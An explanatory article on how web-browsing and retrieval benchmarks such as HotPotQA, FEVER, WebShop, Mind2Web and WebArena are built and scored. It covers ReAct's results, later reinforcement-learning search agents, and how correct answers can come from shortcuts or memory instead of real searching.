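# Benchmarks for web-browsing and information-retrieval agents: how WebShop, Mind2Web, WebArena, HotPotQA and FEVER are built and what their success rates measure

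## How is a web agent tested, and what is a success rate?

A web agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a goal by reading web pages and taking actions such as searching, clicking and typing. Researchers test web agents with benchmarks, each of which has a set of tasks, an environment where the agent attempts them, and an evaluator, a program, model or person that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The main result is usually the task success rate, the share of tasks that the evaluator judges complete. Five well-known benchmarks are HotPotQA, FEVER, WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena. Their tasks range from answering a trivia question using Wikipedia to editing a file on a software-development site.

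### One task from start to finish

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three text commands for using Wikipedia, and wrote out a few solved tasks by hand so that the model could copy the format. In one of these tasks, the goal is to answer a question, shortened here to "Who did Matt Groening name the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after?" The first action is a search for "Milhouse", which returns the opening sentences of the Wikipedia article. This returned text, called an observation, mentions Groening but doesn't give the origin of the name. The second action searches the page for "named after", as a person would with Ctrl+F, and the new observation is a sentence tracing the name to US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The third action ends the run with the answer "Richard Nixon", which the evaluator compares with the stored answer.

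Other web agents run some version of the same loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action from the action space, the set of actions that the benchmark allows. It then gets a new observation, and so on until it stops or runs out of steps. The full record of observations and actions is the trajectory. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent's context at step $t$ is

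$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, and the agent's policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. Their method also lets the model write "thoughts" between actions, for instance a plan for what to search next. A thought lengthens the context and changes nothing in the environment.

The language model only produces text. Other software turns that text into a command, fetches the page and controls how much of the history is included in the model's next input. This software, together with its prompts, memory and tools, is called the scaffold.

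A full website gives an agent more to observe and more ways to act. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can present a page as HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, a compact list of the page's meaningful elements with their roles and text, made for assistive software. Each element has a number, so an agent can put a product in the basket by clicking on the number beside "Add to Cart". Such actions may make lasting changes, like a placed order or an edited file, so the evaluator can inspect the site as well as the agent's answer.

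The loop is older than the five benchmarks. *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (Nogueira and Cho, 2016) introduced WikiNav, where an agent could only follow links between Wikipedia articles or stop. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), the origin of the simplified MiniWoB tasks, let agents use a keyboard and mouse. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine, and people judged its answers.

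### Five benchmarks, two of them converted

HotPotQA and FEVER were originally built to test question answering and automatic fact-checking, not agents. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could combine facts from more than one document. They showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. The program then received either ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, or the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn Wikipedia sentences into short claims, alter many of them, and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The baseline program fetched documents by word overlap, selected sentences from them and chose a label. Neither benchmark required a program to read one page and then decide where to look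 next.

That requirement came in 2022, with the ReAct experiments. By then, language models could answer many such questions by writing out their reasoning, but they also made up facts along the way. Yao and colleagues wanted to see whether looking things up would help. The two datasets suited this test because their questions demand retrieval as well as reasoning, and because they include the answers, so scoring needed no human judges. The researchers gave the model only the question or claim, without the supporting paragraphs, and supplied the three commands from the Milhouse example. A right answer to the same questions was now supposed to show that the model could search for information, although a model that remembers the answer can still give it without searching.

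The other three benchmarks were designed for agents from the start. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon, where an agent must buy an item that fits a written instruction. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out tasks on real websites and saved the pages; a model must predict each recorded action. WebArena uses working copies of websites that the tester hosts and can reset: a shop, a discussion forum, a software-development platform and a store-management system. It also provides aids such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia.

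| Benchmark | Introduced | Environment | Tasks | Allowed actions | An attempt succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 2018, Yang and colleagues | Wikipedia text | 112,779 questions | search, look up, finish (added in 2022) | the answer matches the reference exactly |
| FEVER | 2018, Thorne and colleagues | Wikipedia text | 185,445 claims | search, look up, finish (added in 2022) | the label is right (the 2018 rule also demands correct evidence for supported and refuted claims) |
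| WebShop | 2022, Yao and colleagues | simulated shop | 12,087 instructions | search, choose a button or option | the purchase earns the full reward of 1 |
| Mind2Web | 2023, Deng and colleagues | saved pages from 137 sites | 2,350 tasks | click, type, select an option | every step matches the recorded demonstration |
| WebArena | 2023, Zhou and colleagues | self-hosted sites | 812 tasks | click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go back, forward or to an address | the answer or the state of the site passes that task's check |

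The benchmarks' task counts are not directly comparable because some include training tasks. All 812 WebArena tasks are for testing. Mind2Web sets aside 1,341 of its 2,350 tasks for testing, and the ReAct experiments on WebShop used 500 test instructions.

### The success rate and what has to stand still

For $N$ tasks, let the verdict $v_i$ be 1 if the evaluator accepts the attempt at task $i$ and 0 if it does not. The task success rate is the mean of the verdicts:

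$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, built on the model GPT-4, had a success rate of 14.41%, or 117 accepted attempts out of 812. Whether an attempt is accepted depends on choices that the percentage does not show. To interpret the percentage, a reader needs to know at least the tasks, the environment, the allowed actions, the step limit and the evaluator.

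Even the set of tasks in a benchmark can vary. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on WebArena-Verified, a later version of WebArena, for only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia text that the other 23 need. Including those 23 could change the success rate by up to 2.8 percentage points. WebArena-Lite, a popular short version, keeps 165 tasks, so each task changes the score by 0.6 percentage points.

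The environment has to start each test in the same state. If one agent deletes a product review, the next agent gets a different shop, so WebArena includes scripts that restore the starting state. The actions an agent is allowed to take also determine how hard the test is. In the ReAct experiments, the search command returned only the first five sentences of an article, and only if the model gave the article's name. Yao and colleagues chose this command knowing that ordinary retrieval programs were much stronger.

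Step limits vary widely. The ReAct experiments allowed seven steps on HotPotQA and five on FEVER, while Nakano and colleagues allowed up to 100 browsing actions. Recent work on WebArena's successors uses limits of both 25 and 50 steps, so an agent that needs 30 steps for a task fails under the first limit and may pass under the second. But extra steps did not improve the ReAct agent's results on HotPotQA and FEVER.

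The evaluator can change the score more than any of these. On the same FEVER tasks, the baseline program of Thorne and colleagues scored 50.91% when only the label counted and 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. Evaluators also make mistakes, so *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports success rates corrected through human review. The formula gives the share of attempts that the evaluator accepted, which equals the share that succeeded only if the evaluator makes no errors or its errors cancel out.

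In November 2026, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reported a top success rate of 62.3% under a 50-step limit, shared by two systems: OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT 6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. Web agents have improved enormously since WebArena's 14.41% in 2023, but the two figures can't be used to calculate by how much, because WebArena-Pro has different tasks on different sites. Success rates also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around the model. Agents on a plainer scaffold, GenericAgent, reached at most 30.3% on WebArena-Pro, but they used other models, so the gap between 30.3% and 62.3% combines the effects of model and scaffold.

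### What the number is evidence of

Even when all five choices are fixed and public, a test may not measure the ability that people want to know about. The degree to which it does is its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates the idea with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its makers offer it as a test of reasoning, but a model also needs to read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so one that reasons well but multiplies badly loses points. A model that saw the questions during training scores higher than its ability warrants, and scores do drop on newly written problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more wary of treating it as a measure of logical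 reasoning in general. Validity therefore depends on the claim being made from a score as much as on the test.

For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides the problem into task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the evaluator returns a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded. The Milhouse question can violate either condition. Task validity fails when a model remembers the Nixon connection from training and answers without any skill at searching. Outcome validity fails when a model searches properly and answers "President Nixon", but is marked wrong because exact matching requires "Richard Nixon".

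In a review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles present any evidence that their benchmark measures what it should, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. The reviewers count WebShop as partly real because its shopping requests come from real people but its shop is a mock-up.

### Realism, repeatability and automatic scoring

Designers of web benchmarks want realistic websites, tests that anyone can repeat under the same conditions, and scoring that needs no human judge, but these goals conflict. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that tasks should be varied and interesting, but also need a well-defined reward and must stay reproducible even though the web keeps changing.

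Testing an agent on the live web is more realistic, but it makes answers harder to score. WebGPT searched the real internet and wrote open-ended answers, which people had to compare. The ReAct experiments scored answers automatically against a fixed key, but the agent read current web pages. For one question about the size of a hotel, the key was out of date because the hotel had since grown, so an agent that found the newer figure gave an answer that didn't match the key.

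WebShop instead trades realism for repeatability. Its search engine returns the same results every time and a formula computes the reward, but the site is a single shop with simple pages. Deng and colleagues count 38 elements on the average WebShop page, against 1,135 on the real pages in Mind2Web. Mind2Web uses saved copies of those pages, which keeps their complexity and makes the test repeatable. But if the agent takes a sensible route that the human demonstrator did not take, there is no saved page to show it, and the attempt fails.

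Zhou and colleagues present WebArena as a solution, and in their comparison table it is the only one of eight benchmarks that combines interaction, realism, varied tasks and checks of the actual result. The table is the builders' own, but the claim is fair on those four points. WebArena is narrower than Mind2Web, however, with four main sites against 137, and its builders had to write reference answers or checking programs for the tasks by hand. They also excluded CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors) and unannounced page changes, which an agent on the open web has to deal with, because either would spoil a fair comparison between agents.

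## How do HotPotQA and FEVER test search over Wikipedia?

HotPotQA and FEVER include both the answers and the Wikipedia sentences that justify them, so a program could lose points for giving a correct answer without identifying those sentences. When researchers adapted the two datasets to test agents, they kept only the answers.

### Questions that need two articles

HotPotQA's questions are "multi-hop", meaning that a reader has to combine facts from more than one article. In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues found that crowd workers could rarely write a sensible multi-hop question about two arbitrary paragraphs, so they used Wikipedia's links to choose the pairs. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2017 and built a directed graph of its articles, with an edge from article $a$ to article $b$ if the first paragraph of $a$ links to $b$.

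One example from the HotPotQA paper is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to identify this person as Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, which connects the two articles needed for the answer but isn't named in the question. Yang and colleagues drew bridge entities only from a hand-picked set of pages because some articles make poor bridges. Thousands of pages link to a country without having much in common with it, and few crowd workers can ask a good question about the internet protocol IPv4.

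HotPotQA set its procedure to use bridge entities about three-quarters of the time. For the rest, it sampled two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains, and asked for a question comparing them, like "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Some comparisons have yes-or-no answers, which can make them harder to answer from one article. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both.

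The crowd workers wrote a question and an answer for each pair of paragraphs, and marked the sentences they had relied on as "supporting facts". Yang and colleagues later read 100 of the development and test questions and judged that 42% require finding a bridge entity first, 27% are comparisons, and 15% ask for something that meets conditions from both paragraphs. Another 6% need only one of the paragraphs, and 2% have no answer.

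The researchers then removed the easier questions from the test. They first set aside 18,089 questions from workers who mostly wrote questions that needed only one article. They then trained a question-answering model of the best type available in 2018 and set aside the 56,814 questions it answered correctly with high confidence, about 60% of what remained. The development set and the two test sets each have 7,405 questions, all from the other 40%. Scores in 2018 were therefore low partly because the researchers had removed questions that such a model could answer. The remaining questions were hard for that model, but a later language model may answer some of them easily.

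### Searching ten paragraphs or five million

In HotPotQA's distractor setting, a program receives ten paragraphs in random order: the two that the crowd worker saw and the eight others from Wikipedia whose wording best matches the question. In the full-wiki setting, the program must find the right two among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total. Each setting has its own test questions, because the ten paragraphs from the distractor setting would narrow the full-wiki search.

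The 2018 baseline gave the exact answer to 45.46% of test questions in the distractor setting and 25.23% in the full-wiki setting. On the development set, almost all of the drop was on bridge questions, where the score fell from 43.41% to 19.76%, while the score on comparison questions fell only from 48.55% to 43.87%. A comparison question usually names both articles, so a single search can find them. For a bridge question, the reader may need to read the first article to learn the name of the second. The baseline searched only once, using the words of the question, whereas an agent can search again after reading.

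Even when Yang and colleagues gave the baseline only the two paragraphs it needed, so that it didn't have to search, its answer exactly matched the correct one on only 48.38% of the development questions.

### Scoring one answer by hand

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference answer, after a standard clean-up of the text, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of words in the program's answer that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the program's answer, and

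$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The same formulas apply to supporting facts, with sentences in place of words. The joint score multiplies the precisions and the recalls before combining them:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2P_{\text{joint}}R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

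Joint EM is 1 only if both the answer and the set of supporting facts are exactly right.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, the task is to name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" was due. The reference answer is "Malfunkshun", and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the eight in the two paragraphs. Suppose a program answers "Malfunkshun band" and gives sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its supporting facts. It has missed sentence 7, about the singer's death just before the album was due, and wrongly included sentence 8, about the album's eventual release.

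| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Supporting facts | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Joint | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0.53 | 0 |

If the reference answer is "Richard Nixon", exact match gives "President Nixon" a score of 0, even though any reader would accept it. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so "President Nixon" scores 0.5. This is sometimes too lenient, since "Pat Nixon", the name of his wife, also scores 0.5.

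The joint score has a related problem, since it can give partial credit for an explanation that leaves out the sentence containing the answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, describe a program that answered correctly and named one of the two relevant sentences, but not the one containing the answer. Its explanation received an F1 of 0.5, although a user could not have checked the answer with it. In the system they set out to improve, 11.55% of answers came from outside the sentences it gave as its explanation. People also disagree about which sentences are relevant. When Yang and colleagues scored crowd workers against one another, answer F1 was 91.40% but joint EM was 52.30%.

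### Claims, labels and evidence in FEVER

A fact-checker starts with a claim that may be false, so its wording can lead a search to the wrong articles. For example, the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is false because Kauai is in Hawaii, but the evidence is in an article about Kauai that may not mention Fiji.

To produce such claims, Thorne and colleagues gave annotators a sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, along with the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. The annotators wrote short factual claims from this material and then altered them in up to six ways. Their guidelines illustrate the alterations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

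| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

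In the second stage, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from labelled it as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to select the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted the claim. About 17% of claims require more than one sentence. For example, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, an annotator needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different article, about that county's population.

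FEVER's annotators were supposed to set aside what they already knew. For example, the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can have two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues advised labelling such a claim "not enough info". When they rechecked 227 examples, they found 91.2% correctly annotated, and most of the errors were in the evidence rather than the label. The annotators found only about 72% of the evidence sentences that more thorough checkers found.

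The simplest score is label accuracy, the share of claims with the right label. The stricter FEVER score also requires evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, define it so that a claim counts only if

$$\hat{y} = y \quad \text{and} \quad \left(y = \text{not enough info} \;\text{ or }\; E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathcal{E}\right)$$

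where $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ the program's label, $\hat{E}$ the set of sentences that it returned, and $\mathcal{E}$ the collection of evidence sets stored for the claim. A program has to return at least one complete set. With only the first of the two sentences about the riots, it would earn nothing for the correct label.

The development and test sets contain equal numbers of all three labels, so random guessing gives a label accuracy of about 33%. A program that always answers "not enough info" gets the same accuracy, and the same result on the stricter FEVER score, because that label needs no evidence. The 2018 baseline's FEVER score of 31.87% was therefore slightly worse than this constant answer. Its label accuracy of 50.91% was better than random guessing, but it often failed to identify the right evidence sentences.

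In July 2018, 23 teams competed on a new set of FEVER claims. The best system had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%. Volunteers then checked some of the evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 valid evidence sets that the original annotators had missed, so a system could lose points for returning valid evidence. They also found 87 claims labeled "not enough info" even though Wikipedia has the evidence to support or refute them. At least one system had got each of the 618 claims wrong, so annotation errors are probably rarer in the dataset as a whole.

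According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020), most later systems followed the baseline in fetching documents first, then selecting sentences, then choosing a label.

### Search, lookup, finish

ReAct replaced that fixed order with a loop in which an agent takes an action and observes the result. For the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt contained six solved questions for HotPotQA, or three solved claims for FEVER. The three commands are those from the Milhouse example, written `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`. If no article has the name the model gives, `search` returns a list of similar titles.

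One of the solved questions in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The hand-written trajectory has five steps:

1. The opening thought is a plan to find the area first and its elevation second. The command `search[Colorado orogeny]` returns a general description that does not mention an eastern sector.
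2. `lookup[eastern sector]` returns a sentence saying that this sector extends into the High Plains, which are the bridge entity.
3. `search[High Plains]` returns a page that lists two different regions with that name.
4. The next thought is to try the American one. `search[High Plains (United States)]` returns a passage that gives the elevation as about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` submits the answer.

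The question doesn't contain the words "High Plains", so the second search depends on reading the first article. In the third step, the agent must also notice an unhelpful result and recover from it.

FEVER uses the same commands, with a label as the final answer. In a solved example from Yao and colleagues, the claim is that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. The agent finds the page for Christina Aguilera's song and looks up the chart. The result confirms the position but gives no year, so the correct label is "not enough info". A model that supplied the year from its training data and answered "supported" would be marked wrong.

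### Did searching help?

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with several other ways of prompting the same model. In the simplest, the model answered directly. In another, called chain of thought, it wrote out its reasoning first. In a stronger version of chain of thought, called self-consistency, the model wrote 21 separate chains and the most common answer was used. In the "Act" version, the model could use the three commands but wrote no thoughts.

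Two methods switched between memory and search. In one, the model started with ReAct and switched to self-consistency if it ran out of steps without an answer. In the other, it started with self-consistency and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of its reasoning chains agreed on an answer, which suggested the model was unsure.

| Method | Uses search | HotPotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, label accuracy (%) |
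|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | no | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct if unsure | sometimes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency if no answer | yes | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotPotQA, ReAct alone scored slightly below a model that answered without searching. On FEVER, it beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues explain that supported and refuted claims may differ only in a small detail, which makes accurate lookup more valuable. Methods that combined ReAct with self-consistency scored best on both datasets, and needed only three to five reasoning chains to match self-consistency with 21.

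The small gaps don't mean much, because a score near 30% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. The paper's appendix gives ReAct 29.4% on a sample of 500 HotPotQA questions, which is two points above its score in the main comparison and equal to the chain-of-thought score. The choice of model also matters. On the paper's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, GPT-3 scores 30.4% on HotPotQA, a point above PaLM, but it scores eight points below PaLM on FEVER.

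To see why attempts succeeded or failed, the researchers read 200 HotPotQA trajectories, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought. Sound reasoning and true facts supported 94% of ReAct's correct answers and 86% of chain of thought's. Invented facts caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct made more reasoning errors than chain of thought, such as repeating the same thought and command in a loop, and these caused 47% of its failures. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

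In the remaining 29% of ReAct's failures, the answer was right but did not exactly match the reference answer. If that share held for all of its failures, exact match would have understated ReAct's score by about 21 points, more than any gap in the table. The share for chain of thought was 28%, so exact match probably understated both methods' scores without changing which scored higher.

Yao and colleagues took 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer and trained smaller versions of PaLM to imitate them. The 62-billion-parameter version did better on HotPotQA than the 540-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompts. Training on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well. The researchers attributed this to the models memorising facts instead of learning how to look them up.

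ReAct had a clearer advantage on WebShop, a simulated shop. With one solved example in the prompt, it bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 test instructions, compared with 30.1% for Act. Two agents trained for WebShop reached 29.1% and 28.7%, and human experts reached 59.6%. Act could also search the shop, so the ten-point difference is evidence for the value of written thoughts rather than of searching.

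The researchers also tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. ReAct completed 71% of the tasks with its best prompt and 57% on average, against 45% for the best Act prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues from experiments that results like these come from how closely the solved examples resemble the test tasks, not from the thoughts between the actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, made the method perform worse. The critique concerns planning tasks like ALFWorld, so it doesn't establish whether the same explanation applies to the HotPotQA and FEVER results.

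### The scores that ReAct dropped

The `finish` command accepts only an answer or a label. Yao and colleagues therefore reported exact match for HotPotQA and label accuracy for FEVER. They left out HotPotQA's F1, supporting-fact and joint scores, and did not require evidence for FEVER.

The effect is largest for FEVER. The model that answered directly, without using Wikipedia, labelled 57.1% of claims correctly. Under the 2018 FEVER score, it would have received no credit for its correct "supported" and "refuted" labels because it returned no evidence sentences. On a test balanced across the three labels, it could not have scored more than a third.

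The best ReAct combination scored 64.6% without having to supply evidence, so the closest comparison is the 2018 competition winner's label accuracy of 68.21%, although that was measured on a different sample of claims. The winner's official score of 64.21% is closer to ReAct's, but it also required evidence. The older system was still more accurate, though its developers had about 145,000 training claims and ReAct had three examples.

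For HotPotQA, the corresponding number from 2018 is the baseline's 25.23% in the full-wiki setting. Its joint EM there was 2.63%, so about nine in ten of its exact answers came without the exact supporting facts. ReAct's joint score is unknown. People can inspect its trajectories to see what the agent read, as the researchers did for 200 of them. But a program could not simply check that text against the stored sentences from 2017, because the agent was reading current Wikipedia pages, whose sentences no longer match them.

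### Training search agents in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used HotPotQA to train search agents. A common method, Search-R1 from 2025, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the reference. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This method needs many questions whose answers a program can check, which HotPotQA has. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), for example, the agent has one search tool and five turns, and earns a reward of 1 for an exact match. These agents can search with any phrase and receive matching passages, whereas ReAct needed the name of an article.

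Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, trained two open models on a mixture of HotPotQA and Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset. They argue that the Search-R1 training recipe assigns credit too crudely, because when an agent finds the right passage but misreads it, the recipe discourages the good search along with the bad answer. Their method makes adjustments of at most 10% that shift the penalty towards the answer and reduce the credit for correct answers that the agent did not look up.

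| Model | Before training | Search-R1 | With adjusted credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.37 | 36.4 | 44.65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.25 | 45.70 | 52.64 |

*Exact match on HotPotQA (%), from Liu and colleagues.*

The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model now scores well above ReAct with a model 180 times larger. But it trained on HotPotQA questions and had a better search tool, so the comparison is weak evidence of the two models' general ability. These are modest open models, and their scores do not indicate what the strongest systems of late 2026 could achieve. The 52.64% score is also below the 67.5% that Yao and colleagues list for a specialised system from 2021.

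Liu and colleagues also bring back a simple check on evidence by estimating the share of an agent's correct answers for which at least one retrieved passage contained the reference answer. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, this share averaged 76.9% for the smaller model after Search-R1 training and 93.4% with adjusted credit. The check is weaker than HotPotQA's original supporting-fact score because a passage can contain the answer without justifying it. It is almost meaningless for yes-or-no questions because it looks for the answer's letters anywhere in the text, and "no" occurs inside "north" and "know".

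FEVER is not among the seven benchmarks, and it suits this kind of training less well because it has only three labels. An agent that guesses gets the reward about a third of the time on balanced data, whereas a blind guess at a HotPotQA answer is usually wrong.

Training can raise an agent's score without improving its searching. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) divided an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and writing the final answer. They tested all 16 ways of splitting these roles between a trained model and its untrained original, using 1,000 HotPotQA questions. They credited each role with its Shapley value, the average number of points gained by handing that role to the trained model, over every order in which the four could be handed over.

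For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, exact match rose from 18.3% to 44.1%. Reasoning accounted for 45% of the gain, writing the final answer 32%, deciding when to search 18%, and writing queries only 5%. In every model that improved substantially, query writing accounted for at most about a sixth of the gain.

Part of the gain credited to final answers came from formatting. Before training, the same model produced a properly marked answer for only 66% of the questions, and after training it did so for all of them. When the researchers scored Natural Questions more leniently, the final-answer role's share of this model's gain fell from 38% to slightly below zero. One small model, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, stopped searching during training, but its exact-match score on HotPotQA still rose from 1.7% to 17.8%.

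## Does a correct answer show that the agent searched for it?

An agent can answer correctly without doing the search that a benchmark's designers had in mind. The question may need less evidence than they intended, the model may remember the answer from training, or the agent may find a published copy of the answers on the web. Researchers test for these possibilities by removing part of the evidence, the search tool, or the websites that hold the answers.

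### Half the evidence is often enough

One paragraph is enough to answer HotPotQA's question about the Mother Love Bone member's earlier band, although the question was written to require two. The paragraph about Malfunkshun's only album mentions that the band's singer was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. A reader who sees only that paragraph will correctly answer "Malfunkshun".

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how well such shortcuts work. They trained a model that read each of the ten paragraphs separately and answered from the one where it was most confident, so it could never combine facts from two. Its F1 was 67, about as good as the best systems built to combine paragraphs. People who were missing some of the necessary text could still answer more than 80% of the questions. Chen and Durrett (2019),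 in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that scored each sentence on its own and still solved a large number of the questions.

Yang and colleagues, who built HotPotQA, estimated from a manual analysis that 92.0% of the development questions are multi-hop. Their estimate is compatible with Min and colleagues' finding because they judged what kind of reasoning a question calls for, while Min and colleagues tested whether a reader could answer correctly without it. The Malfunkshun question does describe a chain of two facts, but a reader who skips one of them can still identify the right band.

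Shortcuts work best when a system is given only ten paragraphs, because perhaps only one contains an answer of the right type, such as a band or a year. Min and colleagues therefore suggested testing with much larger document collections. An agent that searches all of Wikipedia at least has to find the right paragraph. With ReAct's search by article name, an agent would probably have gone to Mother Love Bone first. The passage search in more recent experiments might return the Malfunkshun paragraph straight away, which would make a correct answer weaker evidence that the agent searched in several steps.

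Later test sets try to stop models from reaching correct answers through shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added paragraphs to HotPotQA that lead a model to a wrong answer if it takes the shortcut. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) built *MuSiQue* by chaining simple questions so that each step depends on the one before. A model limited to single paragraphs scores about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets.

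In FEVER, the wording of a claim can reveal its label. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The annotators who altered true sentences tended to reuse phrases such as "did not" and "failed to", which occur mostly in refuted claims.

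ReAct's label accuracy of 60.9% is about the same as that of a classifier that never saw any evidence. ReAct probably didn't succeed in the same way, because its model was given three examples, whereas the classifier had trained on FEVER's claims and could learn the annotators' habits. But a label accuracy in the low sixties is not enough to show that a system checks facts.

Schuster and colleagues also made a corrected test set. For an existing claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence, so that each piece of evidence supports one claim and refutes the other. Every claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, and its wording alone doesn't reveal the label. A model that correctly labelled 86% of ordinary supported and refuted pairs got 58% right on the new pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

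Other successors to FEVER address different parts of the problem. The second FEVER competition, in 2019, called for claims that would fool existing systems, and then for systems that could withstand them. For *CFEVER*, a Chinese counterpart, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) told their writers to negate claims without simple words such as "not". They also cite an estimate that 87% of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page, so even an agent that does look up the evidence will rarely have to use the results of one search to plan a second.

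### What the model already knows

The simplest test for memory is to ask a model the questions without giving it tools, which researchers call a closed-book test. PaLM scored 28.7% on HotPotQA this way. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 18.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about a seventieth of PaLM's parameters. The largest models of late 2026 store far more facts than either and would presumably score higher.

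Some correct closed-book answers are guesses. About 27% of HotPotQA's questions are comparisons, and many of these name two candidates, so a model that knows nothing about either gets half of them right by guessing. Guessing could in principle account for a large part of a score like 18.3%.

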